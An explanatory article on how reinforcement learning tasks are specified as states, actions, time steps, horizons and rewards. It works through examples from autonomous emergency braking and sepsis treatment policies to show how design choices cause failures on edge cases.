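# Describing human activities as states, actions and rewards, and testing reinforcement learning policies on edge cases

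## What reinforcement learning needs before it can learn

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make better decisions by trial and error. After each action, the situation changes and the program receives a numerical score. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards the actions that tend to bring higher scores. For a long time, researchers used the method mostly on games. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems* (Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues, 2022) describes its move into real applications such as YouTube's video compression, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) has a chapter on its use in training large language models, the programs behind chatbots.

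In supervised learning, the more familiar kind of machine learning, a program learns from examples labelled with the right answers. Reinforcement learning doesn't need these labels, so nobody has to specify how hard a car should brake at each moment. But before learning can start, someone has to write a formalisation, which maps a human activity to states, actions, time steps, a horizon and rewards. For driving, this includes deciding what counts as a time step, what information the car has, which levels of braking are available and how many points to deduct for a collision.

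### The loop and its notation

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new situation, and the agent receives a reward, which is a number. An episode is one run of the task, from an initial condition to its end.

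The usual mathematical form of this loop is the Markov decision process, a bundle of five things written (S, A, P, R, γ):

- S is the set of states. A state is a description of the situation on which, by assumption, the next step and the reward depend.
- A is the set of actions, the options the designer lets the agent choose from at a time step.
- P is the transition function: P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the situation becomes s′ after the agent takes action a in state s.
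- R is the reward function: R(s, a) is the number the agent receives for taking action a in state s.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities in P for the next state depend only on the present state and action. This makes the designer's job hard, because the state has to include anything from the past that still matters for the future.

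A policy, written π, is the rule that selects actions; π(a | s) is the probability of choosing a in state s. In current systems the rule is usually a trained neural network. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the standard definition of what the policy should achieve. The discounted return from time t onward is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

and the aim is a policy that makes the expected value of Gₜ as large as possible. "Expected" has its statistical meaning here: the average over all the ways the episode could go, each weighted by its probability.

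Choosing the discount factor, γ, means deciding how far ahead consequences count. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and a collision is four seconds, or forty steps, away. A 100-point penalty for the collision counts as about 67 points at the moment of decision if γ = 0.99, but only about 1.5 if γ = 0.9.

### A car approaches a crossing

Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote out a full description of this kind for a car that meets a pedestrian on a straight urban road, and trained a braking policy on it in simulation. Their state consists of the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car, for each of the last five time steps: fifteen numbers in all. Every tenth of a second the agent picks one of four actions, which are no braking and braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 metres per second squared. With their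 weights filled in, the reward for a step is

r = −(0.001d² + 0.1) × (speed lost in the step) − (0.01v² + 100) × (1 if the car hits the pedestrian, otherwise 0)

where d is the distance to the pedestrian along the road in metres and v the car's speed in metres per second. The first term makes early braking expensive. Shedding one metre per second costs 2.6 points at a distance of 50 metres and half a point at 20. The second term is the price of a collision, 101 points at 10 metres per second. Nothing in the formula is positive, so the best possible return is zero, which a car earns by driving past without touching the brake.

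Comparing three policies shows how expected return depends on these numbers. A car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) detects a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. In the training simulation, the pedestrian crosses in half of the episodes and stays on the pavement in the other half. This example assumes that the crossing begins when the car is 20 metres away, and it ignores discounting. A policy that never brakes loses 101 points whenever it hits someone, so if it hits everyone who steps out, its expected return is −50.5. A policy that brakes hard as soon as it detects the pedestrian loses between 21 and 26 points in every episode. A policy that holds speed and brakes hard only once the pedestrian moves loses 3 to 5 points in half of the episodes, or at most 2.5 on average. Training should therefore favour the third policy, and the trained policy of Chae and colleagues did drive past standing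 pedestrians without stopping unnecessarily.

The agent is never given a formula for the transition probabilities, P. Its learning algorithm, a deep Q-network, estimates the expected return for each action in each state. After each step, it corrects that estimate by comparing it with the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. The steps come from a simulator that people programmed, including the even odds that the pedestrian crosses, so in practice P is as much a human choice as the reward function, R. The designers' omissions are human choices too. For example, neither the state nor the reward includes a lorry close behind the car, so hard braking loses the same number of points whether or not one is there.

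### When the agent sees only part of the situation

In the braking simulation, the agent receives the pedestrian's position directly, with a little noise added. A camera on a real car provides less information. When the agent receives only part of the situation, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) writes the expanded bundle as (S, A, P, r, O, Z, γ), where O is the set of possible observations and Z is the function that links the hidden state to what the agent observes. The policy now maps observations to actions. Murphy treats full observability, where the observation reveals the whole state, as a simplification researchers often adopt for convenience.

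Two different states can produce the same observation. An empty crossing behind a parked van and a crossing with a child behind the van may look identical from the driver's seat but call for different driving. A policy that reacts only to the current image has to treat them alike. Santana lists two partial remedies: feed the policy several recent observations at once, or use a recurrent network, which carries forward a summary of the past. The braking system's five-step history is a modest version of this, needed because a single position doesn't show whether the pedestrian is walking. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) addresses the same issue while training a simulated pedestrian rather than a car. The pedestrian's body responds to a decision with a delay, so the state includes the pending movement to keep the Markov property.

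A blocked view can make a policy fail much more often. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025) trained speed-control policies on 22,101 recorded steps from CARLA, a driving simulator. The input was greyscale images from one front camera. (They call the image the state, as many papers do, but in the vocabulary above it is an observation.) They then tested each policy in 100 episodes with a small vehicle partly blocking the view of a zebra crossing, and in another 100 with a large van in the way. With few pedestrians about, the policy from one learning algorithm succeeded in 100 episodes behind the small vehicle and 96 behind the van, a gap that chance could explain. The policy from a second algorithm, trained with the same reward labels, fell from 96 successes to 61, and in heavy pedestrian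 traffic from 87 to 42. All of its failures behind the van happened because the car ran out of time before reaching its goal, so a count of collisions alone would miss them.

### The 2022 white paper

In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) warn policymakers that applying reinforcement learning may mean translating complex human activities into discrete states, actions and rewards. They want this translation strictly tested, since "even a robust policy may catastrophically fail when confronted with edge cases". In ordinary machine learning, they argue, the main risks lie in a model's outputs, which one can inspect afterwards, while in reinforcement learning they come from the initial specification of the task, so someone has to examine it before deployment. For this they propose a running record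 of design decisions, called a Reward Report. They support the warning with illustrations, mostly from driving, rather than measurements.

The white paper groups the designer's decisions into four categories. Scoping the horizon means choosing how far ahead the agent plans. If the horizon is too short, a car may learn to slam on the brakes just before a stop sign, and if it is too long, the car may crawl along to save fuel for congestion miles away. Defining rewards means replacing the purpose of the activity with something measurable, such as the absence of accidents instead of good driving. Pruning information means limiting the states and actions, for instance by having the car keep a standard distance from all road users instead of tracking where a pedestrian at the kerb is looking. Training multiple agents means placing several learners in one environment, so each must adapt to the others.

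That last decision changes the crossing a good deal. The pedestrian in the braking simulation follows a script, but in *Modeling Interactions of Autonomous Vehicles and Pedestrians with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) the pedestrian can also learn, with a nine-part state, two actions and a penalty of 10 for a collision. The car's best action then depends on what the pedestrian has learned to expect from cars. Lambert and colleagues, who include the white paper's four authors, argue that designers who prune what the sensors monitor down to the road surface shift the burden of avoiding an accident onto people on foot.

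States and actions need not be discrete, so the white paper's wording is too narrow on this point. Speed and distance in the braking system vary continuously, although the system has only four actions. The policies of Asodia and colleagues output any number between −1 (full braking) and 1 (full throttle). A continuous range removes the arbitrary choice of four braking levels, but a policy that controls only throttle and brake still cannot swerve. The method always requires a fixed and explicit description, whether its entries are categories or real numbers.

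### Catastrophic failures, edge cases and robustness

Three terms in the white paper's warning need definitions. A catastrophic failure is an outcome so harmful that one occurrence can outweigh the gains of many successful episodes. Harm here means actual harm, which the reward may represent badly. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, the simulated pedestrian earns 40 points for reaching the far pavement and loses 120 when a vehicle hits it, so three safe crossings cancel one collision. Those numbers may work well for producing lifelike pedestrians in a simulator, but they would be absurd as a measure of the harm a collision does. The formula of Chae and colleagues has a similar oddity. They made the penalty rise with speed so that the car would slow down even when it could no longer avoid an accident, yet with their weights the penalty rises only from 100.3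 points for a collision at 20 km/h to 102.8 for one at 60 km/h.

An edge case is a possible but unusual situation that is rare or absent in training and ordinary evaluation. This rarity causes problems even during training. Chae and colleagues stored 10,000 past steps and drew 32 of them at random for each update of the network. So few of these came from collisions that the policy kept fluctuating. They fixed this by adding a second store, the "trauma memory", which held only steps from collisions and contributed ten of them to every update. This fix works only for events that occur at least occasionally in the simulation, because a situation the simulator cannot produce will never enter either store.

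A robust policy keeps performing well when conditions vary, so a claim of robustness needs to specify which conditions vary and by how much. Chae and colleagues published these ranges for their braking system. During training, the car's initial speed was between 10 and 60 km/h and the pedestrian moved at 2 to 4 metres per second. The time to collision, which is how long the car would take to reach the pedestrian at its current speed, was between 1.5 and 4 seconds when the pedestrian stepped out. They then ran 10,000 trials at each of sixteen times to collision. They recorded no collisions at 1.5 seconds or above, but the car hit the pedestrian in 0.74% of trials at 1.3 seconds, 18.85% at 1.1 seconds and 61.29% at 0.9 seconds. Their abstract describes a system that avoids collisions "without any mistake in various uncertain environments", but this is true only within the range of times to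 collision used in training.

They explain the collisions as physically unavoidable, which is correct at the top speed. At 60 km/h, a car 0.9 seconds away has 15 metres left and needs 14.2 metres to stop, but the simulation counts any approach within 3 metres as a collision, so no policy could have avoided one. This is less clear at 36 km/h. A car that brakes fully at once stops 3.9 metres short, only 0.9 metres outside the limit. The car covers about that distance in a single time step, so a policy that reacts one step late fails. The collision rate alone does not show which collisions were unavoidable and which resulted from late braking.

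The system also passed every run of the Euro NCAP pedestrian braking test, a standard procedure for new cars. In half of that test the pedestrian walks at 5 km/h, or 1.4 metres per second, which is slower than anyone in training, so the result is some evidence that the policy copes outside its training range. That evidence is limited because these runs set the time to collision at 4 seconds, the longest the policy had trained on. The road was always straight and there was always one pedestrian, who in training either crossed or stood still. None of the 160,000 trials behind the collision rates included a person who steps out, hesitates and turns back.

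## Choosing the states, actions and time steps

A simulator can leave out a dangerous situation, as the braking simulation left out the pedestrian who turns back. A policy can also fail to learn to handle a dangerous situation that occurs often in training, if the designer gave it the same state as a harmless one. The choice of actions and time steps can cause similar problems. Researchers have argued over all of these choices in the treatment of sepsis since 2018, which shows how hard it is to tell a good choice from a bad one.

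### Two situations in one state

In symbols, the Markov property is the requirement that

P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) = P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, …, s₀, a₀)

Whether this holds depends as much on how the activity is described as on the activity itself, which is why the braking system's state covers five time steps instead of one. Gilbert and colleagues warn that if an agent's observations aren't enough to predict what the system will do next, the results range from unexpected behaviour to total failure.

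People who define a state often know that it leaves out something relevant. In *Designing Rewards for Rewarding Designs*, Nath, Jayawardana and colleagues (2026) asked 353 people to design chairs on a screen and described the task as a Markov decision process. The state is the current chair, given by 21 features such as leg type and colour, and an action is changing one feature or pressing "save" or "reset". The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that the state should also include the chairs a person has already saved, because people rarely repeat a design, but they leave these out of the notation for simplicity. Someone who has just pressed "reset" after saving a red chair therefore has the same state as someone who has not begun, though this matters little in chair design.

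On the road, the same omission can cause collisions. Suppose that 98% of the pedestrians a car meets at the kerb never step out, and the other 2% step out half the time. The car loses 2 points for braking, which always prevents a collision, and 100 points for a collision. If the state is just "pedestrian at the kerb", a car that doesn't brake hits someone in 0.02 × 0.5 = 1% of encounters, for an average penalty of 1 point. That is less than the 2-point penalty for braking, so the best policy for this state is never to brake.

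If the state distinguishes the two groups, perhaps by including where the pedestrian is looking, the agent brakes only for the risky group, because not braking for someone in that group loses 50 points on average. The average penalty falls to 0.02 × 2 = 0.04 points and the collisions disappear. The streets, pedestrians and rewards are the same in both versions, so the choice of state alone caused the failure.

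More training doesn't help, because the agent would only become more certain that braking at the kerb loses points on average. A larger penalty for collisions doesn't replace the missing information either. At 300 points per collision, not braking would lose 3 points on average, so the agent would brake for everyone and lose 2 points each time, fifty times the average loss of a policy that can distinguish the groups. Even an imperfect sensor does much better. If it flags 90% of the risky pedestrians and 5% of the harmless ones, and the car brakes at every flag, the average loss under the original penalty is 0.23 points, and the car hits one pedestrian in 1,000 encounters instead of one in 100.

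### A limit on what merging can cost

Designers merge states on purpose, since no algorithm can learn separately about every possible street or patient. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, proved a limit on what this can cost. Their result uses the quantity Q*(s, a), the expected discounted return for taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Suppose a designer merges two states only if

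|Q*(s₁, a) − Q*(s₂, a)| ≤ ε for every action a

and then uses the best policy for the merged description in the original problem. In every original state, that policy's expected return falls short of the optimum by at most

2ε / (1 − γ)²

In the proof, averaging over merged states shifts the estimate for an action by up to ε, and since each estimate builds on later ones, the shifts can add up to ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ). The estimate for one action can therefore be too high by this amount while the estimate for the best action is too low by the same amount, so the chosen action falls short by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). The policy may repeat this mistake at every step, which gives the bound its second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

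The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, rewards scaled between 0 and 1, and an exact solution of the merged problem. With these rewards, no return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the limit is uninformative once ε reaches (1 − γ)/2. For γ = 0.99, that threshold is only 0.005, while returns can be as high as 100.

The pedestrian example fails the condition badly. On a scale where a collision scores 0 and an encounter with no penalty scores 1, not braking is worth 1 with a harmless pedestrian and 0.5 with a risky one. This gap of 0.5 is large enough to void the guarantee even for a single decision, although merging the two states lowers the average over all pedestrians by less than 0.01. Unlike an average, the condition protects rare situations as much as frequent ones, because it compares the two states directly, regardless of how common each one is.

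Checking the condition requires Q*, the solution to the original problem. Abel's later thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), likewise criticises exact merging because it often requires solving for optimal behaviour, which defeats its purpose. Abel and colleagues also prove a version that needs only the rewards and transition probabilities of the merged states to agree within ε. The limit is 2ε(1 + γ(N − 1))/(1 − γ)³, where N is the number of original states. With 750 original states and γ = 0.99, this limit guarantees something only if ε is below about 0.00000007, and nobody can estimate transition probabilities from hospital records that precisely.

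These are worst cases, and merging often reduces performance far less. In one of Abel and colleagues' test problems, a grid of ten rows and four columns where the agent only needs to move up, merging each row into a single state loses nothing. In a randomly generated problem with 100 states, performance declined smoothly as they merged more states. In their taxi problem, where the agent must pick up and deliver a passenger, performance held until ε reached between 0.02 and 0.025 and then collapsed. Abel and colleagues say the collapse happens because the agent can't earn any reward once merging has removed information that the delivery requires. Many real tasks resemble the taxi problem more than the random one, because a single missing fact can ruin an otherwise good plan.

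### Patients as 750 states and 25 actions

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, and the doses they give vary widely. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) trained a policy, the "AI Clinician", to choose these doses. It learned from records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at one teaching hospital in Boston, without treating any patients itself. Learning from recorded decisions like this is called offline reinforcement learning.

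They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps and collected 48 variables for each step, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. If a step contained several measurements of the same variable, they averaged them, as with heart rate, or added them up, as with urine output. A clustering algorithm then formed 750 groups of steps with similar values. Each group became a state, and death and discharge were two additional states.

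For the actions, they divided the doses of fluid and of vasopressor into five levels each: zero, and four ranges that each held a quarter of the non-zero doses. Combining the two gives 25 actions. The highest fluid level covers everything above 530 millilitres in four hours, so 600 millilitres and three litres fall in the same level. The recommended dose is the median of the level the policy picks. The reward was +100 for surviving 90 days and −100 for dying, and γ was 0.99.

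Komorowski and colleagues limited the number of states because they estimated the transition probabilities by counting and worried that, with more than 1,000 states, many would be almost empty. The training set held 13,666 patients with about 14 steps each, or nearly 200,000 steps. If these were spread evenly over 750 states and 25 actions, each combination would have around ten examples, but the real spread is far from even. Finer states would separate more patients who need different treatment, but leave fewer cases for learning what each treatment does.

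The clusters group patients with similar measurements, but the theorem of Abel and colleagues requires similar returns for every action. Two patients with nearly the same measurements may respond differently to a litre of fluid. Komorowski and colleagues did test one consequence of the Markov property, that the chance of leaving a state shouldn't depend on how long the patient has been in it, and found a good fit for nearly all states. They later simulated 2.5 million patient histories from their transition probabilities and the doctors' policy. The simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. This is reassuring about the average patient under ordinary care, but some states could still contain a minority for whom the recommended dose is wrong, since errors that cancel out within a state leave the overall mortality unchanged.

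### Scoring a policy that has never treated anyone

To estimate how well the AI Clinician would do, Komorowski and colleagues used weighted importance sampling. Each recorded patient receives a weight

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π is the new policy, π_b is an estimate of the doctors' policy, and the product runs over all of the patient's steps. The score is the weighted average of the recorded outcomes. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the new policy recommends count heavily, and the rest count for almost nothing. On a separate set of 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors, on a scale from −100 to 100.

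The score also depends on the states, because both probabilities in the formula are conditional on them. Komorowski and colleagues repeated the clustering 500 times to get 500 versions of the doctors' policy, but kept the policy under evaluation the same. In 66.4% of these versions, the lower 95% confidence limit for the AI Clinician was above the upper limit for the doctors, while in the other third the same recommendations had no clear lead.

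In *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce the work with 5,366 patients. They found that, in most runs, a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment. They also argued that four-hour steps are too coarse to capture rapid changes in a patient's condition.

Averaging over a long time step can hide a short drop in blood pressure. Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 75 mmHg for three and a half hours and 45 for the remaining half hour. The four-hour average is about 71, above the commonly recommended target of 65. With one-hour steps, the hour that contains the drop averages 60, and the policy can respond to it.

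In their reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues conceded that four-hour time steps are "quite coarse" and called them an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model acute changes. They objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a small fraction of the patients, all of whom had received both drugs, and had built their own model instead of using the published one. They also explained that when importance sampling is used to evaluate the no-drug policy, it discards patients who received drugs, so the score comes from the healthiest patients.

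That explanation accounts for the odd result, but it also makes any high score from this method less convincing, since a policy can score well by matching the treatment of patients who would have recovered anyway. Komorowski and colleagues deny that this happened with the AI Clinician, on the grounds that it recommends more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Their argument rules out the crudest form of the error, but the patients whose treatment matched the recommendation could still be the healthier ones within each merged state.

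In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) instead varied the design itself. They trained a deep Q-network, from the same family of algorithms as the braking system, to manage blood pressure in sepsis patients, and changed choices such as the input features, the reward and the step length. The method was sensitive to these choices in every case they examined. Using one-hour steps instead of four-hour steps substantially changed the learned policy, but this result does not show which step length is better.

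### Steps of one, two, four and eight hours

Most later studies of sepsis kept the four-hour step. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) report what they believe is the first controlled comparison of step lengths. They took 18,377 intensive care stays from the Boston database, 5.9% of which ended in death, and divided the same records, each up to 80 hours long, into steps of one, two, four and eight hours. They otherwise followed the same procedure for each step length.

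Their agent received 38 measurements per step. A recurrent network condensed the history of measurements and treatments into 128 numbers, which served as the state. This partly restores the Markov property, because two patients with the same current readings but different histories can have different states. The network also predicted the next step's measurements, and its error rose from 0.23 with one-hour steps to 0.44 with eight-hour steps, as one would expect when predicting further ahead.

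There were again 25 actions, but Sun and Tang scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step. The second non-zero level, for example, means 125 to 250 millilitres with one-hour steps and 500 to 1,000 with four-hour steps. The vasopressor levels were the same for every step length because they refer to the highest rate given during the step. The reward was 100 points if the patient survived and zero if the patient died. The learning algorithm could only choose among treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give in a similar state. Sun and Tang estimated that likelihood in two ways, using either a fixed comparison of each state with its nearest neighbours in the data or a neural network that trained alongside the policy.

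Policies with different step lengths make different numbers of decisions, so Sun and Tang had to convert their actions to compare them on the same patients. To test a four-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its action for four steps. Converting the other way is harder. Data in four-hour steps contain no measurements from the second, third and fourth hours, so a one-hour policy can only choose an action for the first. Sun and Tang repeated this action four times, added up the fluid ranges, and picked the four-hour level that overlapped most with the total. For vasopressors, they took the highest level. This conversion removes the main advantage of a short step, the chance to change the treatment after an hour.

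The table gives the results for the policies that used the nearest-neighbour estimate. The main figure is the importance sampling score, which can be read as an estimated percentage of survivors. The doctors' actual treatment scored 94.09. The number in brackets is the effective sample size, a measure of how many patients contribute meaningfully after weighting.

| Test data in steps of | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
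|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (48) | 96.3 (47) | 97.6 (26) | 93.3 (50) |
| 2 hours | 93.5 (74) | 95.2 (81) | 91.4 (45) | 91.8 (81) |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (163) | 94.9 (163) | 94.9 (162) | 94.4 (144) |
| 8 hours | 94.1 (341) | 94.1 (327) | 92.7 (311) | 94.1 (306) |

Sun and Tang conclude that the one-hour and two-hour policies performed best and most consistently, but the table supports this only weakly. On one-hour data, the two-hour policy beats the eight-hour policy by 2.9 points, but their 95% confidence intervals (94.1 to 98.0 and 91.6 to 96.4) overlap. Of the sixteen intervals behind the table, only this two-hour policy's lies entirely above the doctors' score, by 0.03 points. On four-hour data, where the conversion stops the shorter-step policies from using their extra decisions, the first three policies are practically indistinguishable.

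The policies that used the neural network estimate did not follow this pattern. On eight-hour data, the four-hour policy scored highest, at 97.1, while the one-hour and two-hour policies scored 93.6 and 91.7, below the doctors. In nine of the sixteen combinations, the effective sample size fell below the minimum that Sun and Tang set. The eight-hour policy scored 96.9 on two-hour data, but its effective sample size was 2.2, so the estimate rests on the equivalent of about two patients.

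Part of the difficulty comes from the method itself. An 80-hour record contains ten decisions with eight-hour steps and eighty with one-hour steps. If a policy has an independent 90% chance of agreeing with the doctors at each step, it has a 35% chance of matching all ten decisions but only a 0.02% chance of matching all eighty. Sun and Tang soften the policies and cap the weights to reduce this problem, but the shortest time steps still leave the least evidence for judging the treatment, even though in principle they allow the best treatment.

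They also scored the policies with fitted Q-evaluation, which learns to predict a policy's return from the data instead of reweighting patients. On four-hour data, it gives all four policies in the table the same score, 95.30, which suggests that they behave much alike after conversion. However, its confidence intervals may be unreliable. For the one-hour policy on one-hour data, the estimate is 94.38, which falls outside its own interval of 94.69 to 94.90.

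Sun and Tang acknowledge several other limits. They set the minimum sample sizes by hand. To use the same patients throughout, they kept only stays of at least eight hours, which removed about 600 of the 18,995 stays available with one-hour steps. Quick decisions presumably matter most for patients who die or recover within eight hours, so excluding them may understate the value of short steps. The learned policies also distribute doses very differently from the doctors, and nobody can tell from records alone how patients would respond to treatment their doctors seldom gave. The study gives good reason not to treat four hours as a natural default, but it doesn't establish which length should replace it.

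### How far ahead consequences count

The discount factor applies once per step, so its effect depends on how long a step is. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a rough measure of the horizon in steps. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is about 100 steps. A reward 100 steps away still has 37% of its full weight, and the weight keeps falling gradually beyond that.

Sun and Tang trained with γ = 0.99 at every step length. With one-hour steps, a reward 80 hours away is 80 steps away and has a weight of 0.99⁸⁰ = 0.45. With eight-hour steps, it is 10 steps away and has a weight of 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90. The horizon is about 100 hours with one-hour steps and 800 hours with eight-hour steps.

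This can reverse the ranking of two treatments. For example, one treatment might lead to discharge after 40 hours for 70% of patients and death for the rest, while another saves everyone but takes 80 hours. With one-hour steps, the quick treatment is worth 70 × 0.99⁴⁰ = 47 points and the slow one 45, so the agent chooses the quick one. With eight-hour steps, the slow treatment is worth 90 points and the quick one 67, so the agent chooses the slow one. The example is extreme, but the study did vary both the step length and the horizon in hours. Giving one-hour steps the same horizon as eight-hour steps would have required γ = 0.9987. Sun and Tang scored the finished policies without discounting, so the problem affects the training of the policies but not their evaluation.

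Discounting also explains why the car in Gilbert and colleagues' stop-sign example brakes too late when its horizon is short, which wears out the brakes and makes other drivers react defensively. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and can either brake gently now or brake hard three seconds later. With γ = 0.9, a penalty three seconds away counts for 4% of its size, so the car waits unless the penalty for hard braking is more than about 24 times the penalty for gentle braking. With γ = 0.99, the later penalty counts for 74%, so the car brakes early if the penalty for hard braking is more than about 1.35 times the penalty for gentle braking.

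When the horizon is too long and the car crawls, the drivers behind it lose patience. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that many practitioners favour longer horizons because they let the agent take more consequences into account. In principle this is right, provided that the description includes those consequences. The slow car fails because its description includes fuel and distant traffic but not the people behind it. (The next section, "Choosing the reward", covers flaws in the reward itself.) A single horizon may also not suit every driving decision, because a car has to react to an obstacle at once, plan a merge over the stretch of road in view, and choose a route for the whole journey.

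A longer horizon also makes merging states riskier. Under the bound proved by Abel and colleagues, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the maximum loss from 200ε to 20,000ε, while the largest possible return rises only from 10 to 100. A designer who wants the agent to plan further ahead therefore needs a more precise state description to keep the guarantee.

### Long actions and missing actions

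One way to plan over long periods without making a decision every moment is to let an action last for several steps. Researchers call such an action an option. It consists of a condition for starting, a rule for what to do meanwhile and a condition for stopping. "Change to the left lane" might take three seconds, or thirty steps of a tenth of a second. For an option that lasts k steps, the expected return is the average of

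Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₖ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)

where V is the expected return from the state in which the option ends.

The stopping condition determines when the agent can respond to an edge case. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 90 metres during the lane change. If the option stops only when the car has reached the left lane, the agent can't respond to a motorcyclist who appears halfway through. The designer can add a rule that ends the option early, but has to know in advance what should trigger it. Similarly, if an eight-hour dose has no such rule and the patient's blood pressure collapses after one hour, the policy makes its next decision seven hours later.

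Long steps also make it harder to tell cause from effect in recorded data. Within a four-hour step, a doctor may see the blood pressure fall and raise the vasopressor dose in response. The record for that step contains both a low pressure and a high dose but doesn't show which came first, so an algorithm may wrongly attribute the fall to the drug. Sun and Tang reduce this risk by pairing each state with the treatment given in the following step, but they still have to summarize everything the doctors did in each four-hour step with one total and one maximum.

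A policy cannot include an action that the designer left out, however long the agent trains. The agent picks the best available option even when all of them are bad. In the pedestrian example with merged states, the agent could only brake or drive on. A third option, slowing down slightly, would carry a penalty of half a point and reveal whether the pedestrian belongs to the risky group. The agent could then slow down for everyone and brake only for the risky 2%, with no collisions. The average penalty would be 0.54 points, compared with 1 point for driving on, even though the initial state still doesn't distinguish the two groups.

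The same calculation applies to a "call for help" action that hands the decision to a person who can tell the groups apart. If the penalty for a call is below 0.96 points, the agent calls at every kerb, because it can't distinguish the pedestrians who warrant a call from those who don't. With a higher penalty, it never calls. Besides adding the action, the designer has to set a sensible penalty for it and give the agent some sign that a situation is unusual.

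In every state, the AI Clinician recommends one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It has no action for requesting another treatment or leaving the decision to a doctor. Komorowski and colleagues note that sepsis care also involves controlling the source of the infection and managing failing organs, but including these treatments would have required a much larger dataset. If a patient needs surgery to drain an abscess, the policy can only adjust the fluids and the vasopressor. Komorowski and colleagues intended the system to advise doctors, who can order the surgery or ignore the advice, but these options are available only while a doctor stays in charge.

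For safety, they also deliberately removed actions by excluding transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training data, so that the policy would recommend only treatments doctors had already used several times. In 513 of the 750 states, the policy recommended an action that more than 5% of the doctors had chosen. The restriction protects most patients from untested treatments, but it also prevents the policy from recommending a treatment that a rare patient needs if doctors almost never give it to others in the same state.

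## Choosing the reward

The AI Clinician's reward depends only on whether the patient is alive after 90 days. The policy receives the same 100 points for a patient who survives on permanent dialysis as for one who recovers fully. Most activities have several aims, and the designer has to combine them into a single number. Gilbert and colleagues write that specifying rewards "often amounts to a decision of public policy". A driving reward, for example, implies how much delay is acceptable to make a pedestrian safer, whether or not anyone has discussed it.

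### Many aims, one number

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, list what a driving reward ought to measure: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on people outside the car. The usual way to combine such aims is a weighted sum:

r = w₁ × safety + w₂ × progress + w₃ × comfort + w₄ × traffic rules

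The weights determine how much of one term the agent will trade for another. If a metre of progress adds 1 point and a hard stop subtracts 5, the agent will accept a hard stop whenever it gains more than five metres. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) sorted published driving rewards into these four groups and found that most papers simply add the terms up. Without explicit weights, the trade-offs depend on the scale each term happens to have.

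Leaving an aim out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers that leave out comfort entirely, and found that fuel and other running costs are consistently missing. A term can also omit relevant details. In the simplest safety term they describe, every collision subtracts the same number of points, whatever the car hits and however fast. Suppose a car can no longer stop, and can either scrape a bollard at walking pace or swerve, which has a 90% chance of hitting a pedestrian and otherwise hits nothing. If a collision subtracts 100 points, scraping the bollard loses 100 points and swerving loses 90 on average, so the best policy under this reward is to swerve towards the pedestrian.

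Double counting distorts the exchange rates less visibly. Knox and colleagues give the example of a reward that penalises both collisions and repair bills, which counts damage to the car's own bodywork twice but harm to people only once. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) separately penalises crossing a lane marking, distance from the lane centre and sideways distance from the planned route. If the route follows the lane centre, a car that moves over to give a cyclist more room can incur all three penalties. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each penalty is 1 point and the expected harm of passing close to the cyclist is 2 points. Moving over would be the better choice if it incurred one penalty, but with all three it loses 3 points, so the reward favours passing close.

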